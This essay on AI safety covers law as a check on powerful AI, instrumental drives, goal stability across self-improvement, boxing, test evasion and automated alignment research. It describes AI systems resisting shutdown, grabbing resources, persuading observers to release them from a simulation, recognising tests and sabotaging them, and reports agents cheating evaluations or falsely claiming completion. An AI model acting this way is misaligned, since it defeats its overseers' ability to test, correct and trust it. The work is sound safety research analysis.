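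Hanson (2012), in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, compares robots to a younger generation that has grown stronger than its parents. In rich countries, the young mostly honour the pensions of unrelated old people. If robots used the same contract law among themselves as with humans, they would hesitate to break it, for fear that their own contracts would fail too. Humans would not need to own much, because in the very fast economy Hanson expects, output might double every month, and a pension that kept pace would be 4,096 times as large after a year.

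Chalmers replies that old and young people are nearly equal, whereas humans and superintelligent machines would not be. Humans might have too little to offer in exchange, and the machines might have little reason to respect human law. He mentions what happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. In his original article, he suggested that the machines' laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

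Katja Grace, in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, starts from a simple calculation. Let V be what a person's property is worth to an AI system, C the cost of taking it, and H the value of whatever the person would otherwise produce with it. At first glance, taking it pays when

V − C > H

If the property is worth 100, seizing it costs 20 and the owner would produce 5, the system gains by seizing it. Greater ability strengthens this incentive, because force costs less and human work loses its value. But if the seizure deters other systems from trade worth 1,000, the system loses overall. Hanson's argument depends on this lost trade, and Grace says she came round somewhat to his view.

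Assadi has recently defended the case in more detail. Alaska's total wealth, excluding federal property, is about a trillion dollars, and the other 49 states could take it by amending the constitution. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everybody else's property would then look unsafe and the economy would suffer. A machine that wanted only paperclips might reason the same way, and earn money to buy them instead of risking a revolt. He would therefore give AI systems property rights, so that they had something to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a similar proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that present law puts humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although the conflict would badly harm both. If AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for harm, small repeated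 deals would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

Assadi concedes that his argument fails if one system far outstrips everyone else, because it would have no trading partners to frighten. The argument also weakens if AI systems can coordinate well enough to do without property law, or if they agree to protect only one another. He thinks none of this likely, and he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone at 5 to 10 per cent. His conclusion is therefore reassuring largely because he doubts that such an explosion will happen.

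His historical cases support the same conclusion. He regards the colonization of Tasmania in the nineteenth century as the most plausible example of a total seizure that served the interests of those who carried it out. The colonists were far stronger, shared no legal system with the Tasmanians and found no authorities to bargain with. He contrasts this with Amazon, which is vastly more sophisticated than a man who sells ice cream on the beach, yet the man's property is safe. But Amazon and the ice cream seller are both subject to a state stronger than either of them. If the machines became stronger than the state, the comparison would no longer hold.

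The underlying weakness, according to Bostrom, is that a system that obeys the law because it benefits from doing so will stop when it no longer benefits, and its earlier behaviour may give no warning. It could instead be made to care about the law for its own sake, but as one reader commented under Hanson's post, anyone who can do that could presumably give it other good values as well. Chalmers also concludes that Hanson's approach works only if the machines' motives are close enough to ours, which somebody has to ensure. Law could restrain many systems of comparable strength, and might keep the peace for some time as they became more capable, but it would not replace design once one of them was much stronger than the rest.

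### Would it simply leave people alone?

A machine that cares only about chess has no reason to hate anyone. But the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, that such a machine would behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless its designers took great care.

Omohundro argues that a sufficiently capable chess robot would have a reason to improve itself, because it can see that better algorithms would improve every game it plays from then on. It can also see that a later version with different goals would play less chess, so it has a reason to protect its present goal. It has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would then play no chess at all. More energy, matter and computing time would help it play better, and it has no particular concern for whoever owns them now. Nobody has to program any of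 these aims, because they follow from the goal of playing chess, and they would follow from most other goals too. In the accompanying paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro calls them drives, meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

Simple countermeasures may not be enough. Omohundro suggests that if designers gave the robot a revulsion against changing its own code, it might build a second agent to run the changed version. He thinks it could sometimes get resources without force. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he lists trade first, followed by manipulation, theft, domination and murder. A system's choice among them would depend on the disadvantages of each, as in Grace's calculation.

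Bostrom calls the general idea instrumental convergence, and he argues that even a machine with a modest goal may keep using more resources. Suppose its goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and then to check the count, since each check makes success slightly more certain. If it has no other goals and using resources has no downside for it, it never has a reason to stop. Humans could interfere, and their bodies contain matter it could use.

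The best reply is that all this describes an unusual kind of agent. Someone who loves chess does not rob a bank to buy a faster computer, because chess is one of many things she cares about and she pursues it within limits. Existing programs have limits too. Omohundro expects these limits to disappear, because agents with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. A person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle. Omohundro thinks a self-improving system would remove every such weakness and end up maximizing a single measure of value.

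Bostrom himself doubts part of this. An agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit it loses little by staying somewhat inconsistent. An agent could also be perfectly consistent and still give great weight to leaving other people's property alone, since consistency doesn't determine what it values. Bostrom sees limits to the other drives too. The reason to survive depends on having a goal that extends into the future, and gathering resources may not be worthwhile where it takes great effort or where strong rivals already hold them.

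These replies count heavily against Omohundro's claim that nearly every advanced system would behave like his chess robot. They give much less support to the hope that a machine would leave us alone without being designed to. For that, its goals would have to be limited in time and scope, and the limits would have to survive each redesign. Customers pay for systems that complete long tasks despite obstacles, which gives companies a reason to build something closer to the chess robot.

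## Can goals be built to survive repeated self-improvement?

A limit on an AI system's goals stops protecting people if later versions of the system lose it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out Friendly AI, a research programme to find goals that stay in place however far a system improves. He ruled out any method that depends on the system having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail as the system improved. As a precaution, he also assumed that nobody could restrain the system by force. *What is Friendly AI?* describes the task as giving an AI a nature that people could easily relate to, rather than adding safeguards to a hostile one.

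In a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter published in 2008, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that a system able to change its goals would also need a motive to do so. He was answering the many people who had told him that no goals could be made to last, because a powerful system could rewrite its own code and remove whatever its designers had put there. He wrote that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not now want people to die. In the same way, a system with goal X will judge every possible successor by how much X it would bring about, and a successor with a different goal will usually do badly by that standard.

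If this holds at every step, designers would need to get the goal right only once, while they still understood the system, and each later system would protect that goal more skillfully than the one before. Omohundro's chess robot protects its goal for the same reason, and Friendly AI would put that tendency to good use. Muehlhauser and Helm think that giving a system our goals before it outgrows our control may be the only lasting solution.

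The example of Gandhi refusing the murder pill is persuasive partly because the change is large and obvious. In a story by the blogger Scott Alexander, Gandhi is offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only one per cent more willing to kill. He could do a great deal of good with the money. But after taking the pill, he would object slightly less to a second one. A self-improving system could lose its goal in the same way, through a series of changes that each look worthwhile. It could also misjudge what a change will do.

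Even if the argument is right, the company cannot rely on it without the right goal, a system that has that goal, and a dependable way to pass that goal on. Yudkowsky calls it a philosophical failure when the designers choose the wrong goal, and a technical failure when the system does not work the way they think it does.

### Choosing the goal

Most of *Creating Friendly AI* is about the structure of a goal system and leaves its content open, according to a summary of the book. Yudkowsky shows why structure matters by imagining a planet where two political parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about the facts. If a Dexter programmer gives a traffic system the goal of keeping cars on the right, the system will keep them there even if this kills people, and will build successors that do the same. If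 its goal is instead to reduce accidents, it can discover that the programmer was wrong.

He wanted this to work for moral mistakes too. The ideal system would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was, because it would be sensitive to what they had meant. It could redesign itself if someone later found a better philosophy of Friendly AI.

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed supplying the content through what he called coherent extrapolated volition. A person's extrapolated volition is roughly what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish to be, and had grown up further in the company of others. The system would estimate this for humanity and act where the results agree. Designers would specify this procedure instead of settling ethics themselves. If ancient Athenians had built a system to preserve their values,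 it would have preserved slavery, which a system that extrapolated those values might have abolished.

People might still disagree after this reflection. If they do, the system either does very little or needs a rule for weighing their wishes against one another, and whoever writes the rule reintroduces some of their own values. Someone must also decide whose wishes count, for instance whether to include future people or animals.

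*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* raises a more serious objection to the extrapolation, which stops when a morality approves of itself and no longer calls for any change. Many different moralities could pass this test, because it doesn't refer to the values people started with. Someone who begins by caring about both fairness and kindness might keep removing conflicts between them until only a rule about equal shares is left. That rule could be stable but cruel. Designers could tell the system to reject any result that people today find horrible, but an Athenian slaveholder might have used the same check to reject abolition.

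The procedure also has a practical problem, because only a very capable system could estimate what billions of people would want under such conditions, and that system would already need the goal of doing so honestly. So a company could not use the procedure to make its first powerful system trustworthy.

### Getting the goal into the system

A system trained to make people smile might learn a goal that tiny pictures of smiling faces would satisfy equally well. While the system is weak, telling jokes may be its best way of getting smiles, so the designers see nothing wrong. The pill argument then becomes a problem for the designers, because the system has the same reason to protect this goal that it would have had to protect the goal of human happiness.

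Sceptics have long used a similar story about a machine that is asked to solve a famous mathematical problem and turns the Solar System into computers to do it. Yudkowsky replied that the story disturbs us only because we all know such behaviour is unfriendly. If a system fully understood the judgement behind that reaction, designers might not have to compromise. Part of the problem has turned out easier than many people expected, because current language models can often make that judgement in words, but this doesn't show that the judgement controls what they do.

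Yudkowsky was most afraid of designers who build algorithms without knowing why they work, and then assume that the result will be friendly. He compared early hopes for neural networks to alchemy. The comparison was a poor forecast of what networks could do, since they now do much of the programming at the companies that build them, but it is more accurate as a description of how well people understand them.

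### Gödel machines

Suppose the company has chosen the right goal and built a system that has it. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine that would change itself only if it could prove mathematically that the change was worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a mathematical formula can refer to itself.

*Gödel Machines* proposes a machine whose starting software includes a proof searcher and a set of axioms, which are statements the machine takes as given. The axioms describe the hardware, the software itself, the goal and whatever is known about the environment. While the machine does its ordinary work, the searcher looks for a proof that a particular rewrite would bring more of what the goal measures than leaving the code alone and searching further. When it finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite. Schmidhuber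 calls every such rewrite globally optimal, because the proof already accounts for the chance that further searching would find a better one.

This guarantee is only as good as the goal and the axioms. In *2006* (2007), a survey of 75 years of AI research, Schmidhuber notes that the user can supply any goal, so a Gödel machine given the goal of calculating the digits of pi would pursue it just as faithfully. He also allows for rewrites that destroy the proof searcher, so the machine would stop requiring proofs if it could prove that it would do better without them.

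*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* adds that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans will not find one either. But people improve software all the time without proving anything, by trying a change and measuring the result. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that some real improvements can't be proved. A computer can list all the improvements that a fixed proof system can establish, but no computer can list all the true ones, because confirming that a new program is better may require confirming that the old one will never produce the right answer, however long it runs. A machine that relies on such a proof system must therefore miss infinitely many real improvements.

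Missing an improvement is acceptable for safety, since it does no harm in itself. But it makes the machine improve more slowly than a rival that accepts changes on weaker evidence, which was Vinge's objection to safety rules in general.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Another difficulty is getting a system to trust a successor that reasons as it does. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in their 2013 paper *Tiling agents*. They say an agent "tiles" when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn, like a pattern that repeats across a floor.

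Imagine a system that acts only after proving that an action is safe. It now wants to build a successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The system cannot check the successor's actions one by one in advance. The successor will be more capable, and nobody can foresee everything it will decide to do.
2. The system does know that the successor will act only when the axioms prove the action safe.
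3. To approve the successor, it therefore needs a general principle: whenever our axioms prove that an action is safe, the action really is safe.
4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, prevents a consistent system from proving this principle in full. Let P be any statement. If a system with ordinary arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it also proves P itself.
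5. Let P be "releasing this virus is safe". If the system proves the principle for every action, it proves it for this one, and by Löb's theorem it then proves that releasing the virus is safe. The same goes for every other action.

The proof depends on a sentence that refers to itself. Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". If L is provable, the system can prove both L and the fact that L is provable, and from these it can prove P. The system can formalize this reasoning, so it can prove that if L is provable, then P is provable. By the principle of trust, if P is provable, then P is true. The system has therefore proved that if L is provable, then P. This is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L. Since L is provable, P follows.

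A machine that rewrites its own code faces the same problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that such a machine would want to be sure that every theorem it proves after the change is true, but it cannot affirm this even of the theorems it proves before the change. The problem also extends beyond arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can reason about sentences that refer to themselves. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

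The successor may still reason perfectly, and Löb's theorem does not imply that it is untrustworthy. People can't prove their own reasoning sound either, yet they train apprentices and appoint successors. The obstacle matters most to designers who want mathematical certainty about the whole chain of successors, which the strongest version of safety by design requires.

### Partial ways round it

One way is to let each successor use slightly weaker axioms. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a stronger set of axioms from proving a weaker set sound. If the first system starts 100 levels up, it can approve a successor at level 99, which can approve one at level 98, and so on until the levels run out. A designer could start a million levels up, so a chain of modest length would never reach the bottom. But it is strange for a self-improving system to be able to prove less at every step, and it could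 never approve a successor with stronger axioms than its own.

To avoid this decline, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power, according to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. The paper also mentions restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. A machine that never changes its proof checker can improve everything else without having to approve a new checker, but it also keeps any flaw in the old one.

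Another approach uses probabilities instead of proof. Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to an agent that reasons this way, but he did not show that such an agent would keep its properties. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport tried to show this in *Understanding Trust* (2025). Their agents use updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would be in.

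In the simplest version, the agent chooses a single plan that covers every situation. Demski and colleagues assume that the agent's success depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. For any plan that includes self-modification, there is then another without it that produces the same behaviour and has the same value, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues admit that this isn't very satisfying, since one calculation determines the whole plan and no version of the agent has to trust another.

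A more realistic agent makes its choices one at a time, and those choices can undermine each other. Suppose you ask it twice to press a red or a green button, and erase its memory of the first choice in between. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, and get $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself. To prove that an agent won't do so, the paper first assumes that such situations don't arise. It calls this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and then tries weaker ones.

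They describe their results as mathematical sketches and think such theorems are a long way from offering much practical advice. The results also concern only motive. An agent that doesn't want to change itself may still have had the wrong goal from the start, or may make a mistake when it builds something new.

### Rice's theorem and programs built to be checked

Some critics of safe design appeal to a broader result, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. No procedure can take any program and always finish with a correct answer about whether it has a given property of behaviour, if some programs have that property and others lack it. If harmlessness is such a property, no software can correctly sort every possible AI system into harmless and dangerous.

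Moser and colleagues apply this to a company that uses an automated gate to decide whether to accept an update. They construct a program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Adding randomness to the gate does not help. Hiding the gate's code makes such a program harder to find, but the program still exists.

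This rules out much less than it may appear to. Yudkowsky points out that, by the same theorem, nobody can tell whether an arbitrary program multiplies two numbers, yet engineers make chips that multiply reliably by using designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer can promise that a bridge will carry 30 tons without being able to judge every possible arrangement of steel. She only has to design one bridge she can make that promise about, and she can add a safety margin.

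He describes how engineers checked a chip with 155 million transistors. A person chose the intermediate steps of a proof, a complicated program filled in the details, and a simple program verified every line. A formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten, provided the verifier works. He suggests that an AI system might combine these abilities and check its own redesigns in the same way. A company could even have an untrusted system write the proof, because the simple verifier would reject any invalid step.

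A company can also limit what the gate has to do. Moser and colleagues show that if the gate examines a fixed number of candidates and gives each a fixed amount of time, it can pick out an improvement whenever there is one, as measured by the score within the time limit. A program that tries to run the whole gate inside itself will not finish in time. But the score can diverge from what people want, even when nobody is trying to cheat.

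They give an example with ten tasks. The first version of the system solves all ten, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores zero. The next version solves one task quickly and eight slowly, and fails the tenth. It scores one, so the gate accepts it, although it can do only nine of the tasks. After five updates the score has risen to five, but the system can do only five of the tasks. An occasional test with a much longer time limit would reveal the loss.

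The mathematics behind these results is old, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge, and the theorem about the gate nearly restates Rice's theorem. The gate theorem applies only to fully automated gates. It does not cover a gate that consults a person, but that does not mean the person is a better judge.

### Trained networks and "guaranteed safe" AI

*Search versus design* compares artifacts whose parts someone designed for a purpose, such as chips and bridges, with artifacts found by search, such as large neural networks. A network gets its abilities from training, which searches by adjusting billions of numbers until the network's answers score well. Before it approves a new aircraft, the US aviation regulator looks at test flights and also at the manufacturer's account of how each subsystem works. An artifact found by search has no such account, because nobody had to understand it to produce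 it.

To prove that a successor keeps a goal, someone has to define the goal mathematically and identify where it resides in the system. Nobody can do this for a large trained network, and no company has proved that its most capable model will pursue an acceptable goal in every situation. Companies still have good reason to use these networks, because no hand-written system is nearly as capable.

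The system itself would have the same problem. If it trains its successor as the company trained it, it cannot prove what the successor will want. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib questions the assumption that capable, goal-seeking systems will naturally try to improve themselves. A system that cares about its goal and knows how unreliable training is might well decline to improve itself. But this reluctance would be a poor safeguard if the system cared little about its future goals, was overconfident, or did what the company told it to do.

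*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper by a large group of researchers, tries to bring back proof without requiring anyone to understand the whole network. It starts from the standards that societies already set for critical infrastructure. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to show that a system is safe, with evidence that justifies high confidence. The approach has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether the system's behaviour meets the specification in that model. A network could propose a plan or write a control program, which the verifier would then check. The paper argues that systems with such guarantees could plausibly remain competitive with those without.

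Verification is promising for narrow tasks. A verifier might show that a program controlling a power station never raises the pressure above a certain value, because engineers can describe the pipes and valves well. It is much harder to show that an AI system doing open-ended biological research will never help to cause an epidemic. The proof would need a model of the biology, the laboratory and the people who read the results, as well as a precise definition of "help to cause".

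*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already pointed out that an agent must assume how probable various environments are before it can prove anything about its own, so its conclusions are no more reliable than those assumptions. Proofs can do without such assumptions only in pure mathematics. They are still useful for removing mistakes in reasoning, which are common, but they can't correct for gaps in the agent's model. The same work attributes AI's recent success to a move from logic to statistical learning, which has become far more true since 2014.

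Proof therefore seems most useful for limited properties that engineers can define exactly. A company might prove that a successor cannot alter its proof checker, or that a program has no route to an outside network if the hardware works as described. These guarantees would help with containment but would not show that the successor has the goals its designers intended.

### A chain of a hundred steps

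Without proof, the company has to accept some chance of losing the goal at each step. Suppose that each system passes the goal to its successor with probability 0.99, independently of what happened before. The chance that it survives n steps is

0.99^n

If each step independently has a 0.99 probability of preserving the system's goals, the probability that they survive 100 steps is 0.37. At 0.999 per step, it is 0.90. For the 49 generations in Chalmers's example, the probabilities are 0.61 and 0.95. A method that looks excellent when a company tests it on one step may be inadequate for the whole chain.

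The calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk, that the risks are independent, and that a goal once lost stays lost. The result changes substantially if any of these assumptions is wrong.

| Assumption | Chance that the goal is in place after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Each step keeps it with probability 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Each step keeps it with probability 0.999 | 0.90 |
| The risk starts at 1 per cent and halves at every step | 0.98 |
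| The method has a 99 per cent chance of always working, and otherwise fails at once | 0.99 |
| Risk of 1 per cent a step, and a 1 per cent chance a step of regaining a lost goal | 0.57 |
| Risk of 1 per cent a step, and a 10 per cent chance a step of regaining a lost goal | 0.91 |

The risk might fall because more capable systems are better at checking their successors, or rise because those successors are harder to check. Failures are unlikely to be independent when every system uses the same training method or verifier. Shared methods can help the chain, as the fourth row shows, but one hidden flaw in them can affect every generation.

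Goals can also change gradually. If each of 100 steps shifts the goal by one unit in the same direction, the goal ends up 100 units from where it started. If the shifts go in random directions, the typical distance is only about ten units. A company should not count on randomness, because a gate that rewards the wrong thing pushes every update the same way, as in the example of the ten tasks.

The ability to repair a wrong goal matters most, and the case for Friendly AI is weakest on this point. By the pill argument, a system that has acquired the wrong goal will not try to restore the original. Later systems can be expected to correct an error only if they can identify it as one by their own standards. For example, a traffic system that aims to reduce accidents will correct a false belief about which side of the road is safer, but if its goal has become keeping cars on the right for its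 own sake, it will have no reason to change that goal.

People might make the repair instead, if the system lets them. Demski and colleagues treat this as another problem of trust, since the AI system must be content to let humans modify it or shut it down. Researchers call this property corrigibility, and each system must pass it on to the next. The repair must also come in time, because a powerful system could do irreversible harm before anyone restores the goal. In the last row of the table, the chain still has a 63 per cent chance of losing the goal at least once in 100 steps.

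## Can a successor be tested first, or made safe by other AI systems?

A company that cannot prove what goals a successor AI system will have can still observe its behavior before releasing it, or use other AI systems to find and repair its faults. Over a long chain of successors, either approach would help most by detecting that a system has lost its intended goal before the next system inherits the fault.

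### The leakproof singularity

At the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009, Chalmers proposed an extreme form of testing, in which the whole intelligence explosion would happen inside a simulated world. Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, wrote up the talk the next day and listed its rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow "no red pills", let in nothing from outside, and go slowly. In the film *The Matrix*, swallowing a red pill gets a person out of a simulation.

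Chalmers's full argument, in the paper that followed, starts from the sensible idea that people should check whether a system is benign before giving it access to their world. A system with a body could harm people directly and would compete with them for space and energy. In a virtual world, it could act freely without affecting ours. If the laws of that world prevented anything from leaving, AI could design AI+ there, and AI+ could design AI++, while people watched and decided whether to admit any of them to our world.

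But people have to be able to observe the system, because one that has no effect on anyone is useless, and observing it already lets information out. The observers could also release it. An AI++ that knew about them could tell them which diseases it would cure and how many people would die while they hesitated, and sooner or later they would let it out. Even without speaking to them, it could persuade them through its behavior if it had learned enough psychology from human writing. The designers would therefore also have to keep information from getting in. They could never do this completely, because they built the simulated world and it contains clues about them. Chalmers concludes that a truly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless".

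This conclusion applies to AI++, which Chalmers assumes can predict its observers far better than they can predict it. He is more hopeful about the early stages. People could probably watch the first AI and AI+ systems for a while without letting them control anything outside. If the systems seemed helpful, people could allow limited communication, and later connect them to the physical world and give them access to their own code. If not, people could leave them in isolation, or run the simulation more slowly while working on others. Chalmers is reluctant to switch off a simulated world, because doing so would be a form of genocide if its inhabitants were conscious.

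He also suggests giving the first systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people can study each generation before the next one exists. He calls this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and admits that it is very far from foolproof. The aversion would give reviewers time that they would not have in a fast self-improvement loop, but only at companies willing to build it in.

One reader of Wood's blog objected that a mind raised without human contact might be too alien to deal with, and would probably think of us as its jailers. AI companies have not kept their systems isolated in this way. Language models learn from human writing, so information about us reaches them before the first test begins. The companies also put their systems to work early. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents, meaning AI systems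 that carry out long tasks by themselves, were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. The only part of Chalmers's proposal still in use is ordinary testing in restricted surroundings.

### What a passed test is worth

A successor can pass a test for a reason that doesn't hold outside the test, like the system trained to make people smile. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a game-playing program rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run to the right.

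The difficulty is greater if the system can recognize a test and has a reason to pass it. Suppose reviewers think a successor has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, and a well-aligned one always passes. If a misaligned one passes only one time in ten, a pass lowers the chance to about 1.1 per cent. If a misaligned one always recognizes the test and behaves well, the chance stays at 10 per cent no matter how many times the test is repeated.

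The British government's AI Security Institute has tried to make its tests harder to recognize. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, put four models to work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. UK AISI reports that improving the simulation helped, and that models could not reliably tell records of ordinary tasks run in it from records of real use. But when asked, models could still reliably identify the alignment tests, because the tasks themselves gave them away. A model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or behave better because of it, but testers would prefer not to rely on that.

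Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for hidden misbehaviour, cite a more worrying result. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish companies' production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, such as Hacker-Opus. In the calculation above, this corresponds to a misaligned system that nearly always passes. Testing itself can also be dangerous. In 2026, AI systems under test acted on real outside systems, and Anthropic found one of its own incidents only months later, when it reviewed its records.

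Rare failures are hard to find even when the systems are honest and the tests are realistic. If 3,000 independent trials produce no failure, reviewers can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. If 30,000 agents each did one task, a rate just under that would mean nearly 30 failures. Many might be harmless, but a single one could matter a great deal if the agent that failed was training the successor.

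### Each generation aligns the next

Good hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would tell people how to control it. Automated alignment research gives this job to earlier and weaker machines. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe the plan before criticizing it. It begins with Agent 0, an AI system that people have managed to check for themselves. In particular, they must be confident that it is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The plan then continues as follows:

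1. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on methods for aligning Agent 1, which is somewhat more capable.
2. Together they estimate the probability that Agent 1 is free of scheming.
3. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which joins the research on Agent 2.
4. The same steps repeat, and people hand over more of the research each time.

People would directly align only a system about as capable as themselves, which would align a slightly more capable one, and so on up to superintelligence. The hope is that each gap in capability will be small enough for one system to align the next. Unlike the pill argument for Friendly AI, the plan does not depend on each system guarding its own goal. If researchers find a fault in Agent 7, they can repair it before Agent 7 works on Agent 8.

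The same chain can also pass on faults, as Ord fears. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle" and point out that a misaligned agent could also sabotage the tests that should expose its successor's faults. The chain's safety therefore depends on Agent 0 being aligned, and on somebody noticing when a later agent goes wrong.

### What automated researchers have done so far

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether language models could speed up alignment research as they already speed up the building of their successors. Some early results already existed. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that reduced several safety failures in language models with little human help. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision,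 as every step of the bootstrapping plan requires. The agents did better than human researchers on this problem.

The most extensive study is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). It covered ten kinds of failure that public tests already measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), revealing private information, and exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce it by retraining a small open model. The agents read the literature, wrote up a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and checked its score. They shared their results and kept going for up to 48 hours.

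Chen and colleagues designed the scores to be hard to inflate. They used three to five tests for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60 per cent. They rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and the researchers kept back one further test that the agents never saw.

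The agents improved the scores on all ten failures and, according to Anthropic, closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on every test the researchers had kept back, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents optimized for just one test, the result did not generalize. So the gains generalized in large part because people had chosen a broad set of tests.

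The human comparison covered seven of the ten failures. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans could not see a score and try again, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human methods 20 per cent. The first figure is for the best method found in a long search, and the second is the average of six single attempts. The agents' lead over the best human proposal was much smaller, at 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison is not direct, and that researchers at leading companies might have done better.

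Another experiment tested something close to a real step in the chain. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Within about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is the best evidence yet that a weaker system can do useful alignment work on a stronger one. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, whereas in the main experiments that audit was an independent check.

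Chen and colleagues also say that their tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They add that agents cannot work on a failure so new or so rare that nobody has a test for it. Anthropic's blog calls the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's narrower title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", describes the results better.

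The researchers also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the cheats became a reported method. But the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research, approved the methods and confirmed the cheating. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Errors that nobody intends

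Bowkis and colleagues, who also work at the AI Security Institute, think automated alignment could fail even if no system ever cheats or schemes. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they often cannot. Checking a mathematical proof is a crisp task, while deciding what ten experiments on small models imply about a much larger one is fuzzy, and people may get it wrong in the same direction every time. An agent trained on their approval will learn to repeat their mistakes, and the mistakes left in its work will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

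Human scientists make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. That delay did little harm, but if a company wrongly concludes that a powerful system is safe, it may learn of its mistake from a catastrophe.

There is also reason to expect the agents' errors to be harder to spot than human ones. An agent might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be very unlikely to do this, and a reviewer might not think to check for it. Agents also produce far more work than people can read, and some of their later arguments may be too difficult for anyone to follow. Today's errors are often easier to see. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on impossible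 programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of cases.

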